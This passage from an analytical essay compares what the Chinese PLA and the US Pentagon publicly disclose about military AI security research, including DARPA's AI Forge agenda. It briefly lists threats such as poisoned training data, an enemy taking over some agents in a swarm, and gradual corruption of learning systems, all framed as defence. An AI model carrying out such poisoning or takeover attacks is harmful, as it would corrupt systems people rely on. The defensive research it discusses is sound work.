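The opposite mistake is to assume what the secret calls contain. They don't necessarily cover deceiving an enemy's AI just because PLA writers discuss it and the public calls don't mention it. By that reasoning, a public call for attacks on AI would be evidence of a programme, and the absence of one would be evidence of a secret programme, so no document could count against the theory.

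The PLA discloses some of its sensitive needs. Probasco and colleagues call its public requests "strikingly explicit" about capabilities for space, cyber and psychological operations. If it can openly ask companies for those, it could also ask for defences against adversarial examples. The lack of such requests in its public calls is therefore some evidence of low demand, but far too weak to rule out a substantial classified programme.

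### What the US military discloses

The Pentagon is more open about its aims in this field. DARPA's current AI Forge programme, run with the National Science Foundation and a government centre for AI standards, has a public research agenda aimed at universities. *AI Forge* sets out 15 challenges, five each on understanding how models reach their answers, keeping AI systems under control and making them robust to attack.

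DARPA's agenda describes the threats in some detail. One challenge is to make models resilient to poisoned training data without assuming that anyone can find all the bad examples. Another is to keep a group of AI agents working together after an enemy takes over some of them, like the captured robot in a swarm. A third concerns systems that keep learning in the field, where an attacker could corrupt them gradually. DARPA plans to update the agenda every six months.

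No public document from either CMC organ explains its thinking about AI security in this way. But the Chinese list of 2022 is otherwise more informative than the American AI Forge agenda. The list gives a budget cap, a deadline, a number of winners and measurable targets for each topic. The agenda gives no budget, awards or numerical targets, and it doesn't name the eight AI companies that helped shape it at a workshop in January 2026.

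One document invites ideas and the other specifies work, so comparing them isn't a fair test of overall secrecy. AI Forge is about protecting American systems, and none of its 15 challenges is about deceiving an opponent's AI. If the Pentagon pays for that kind of research, it may well keep much of it secret too.
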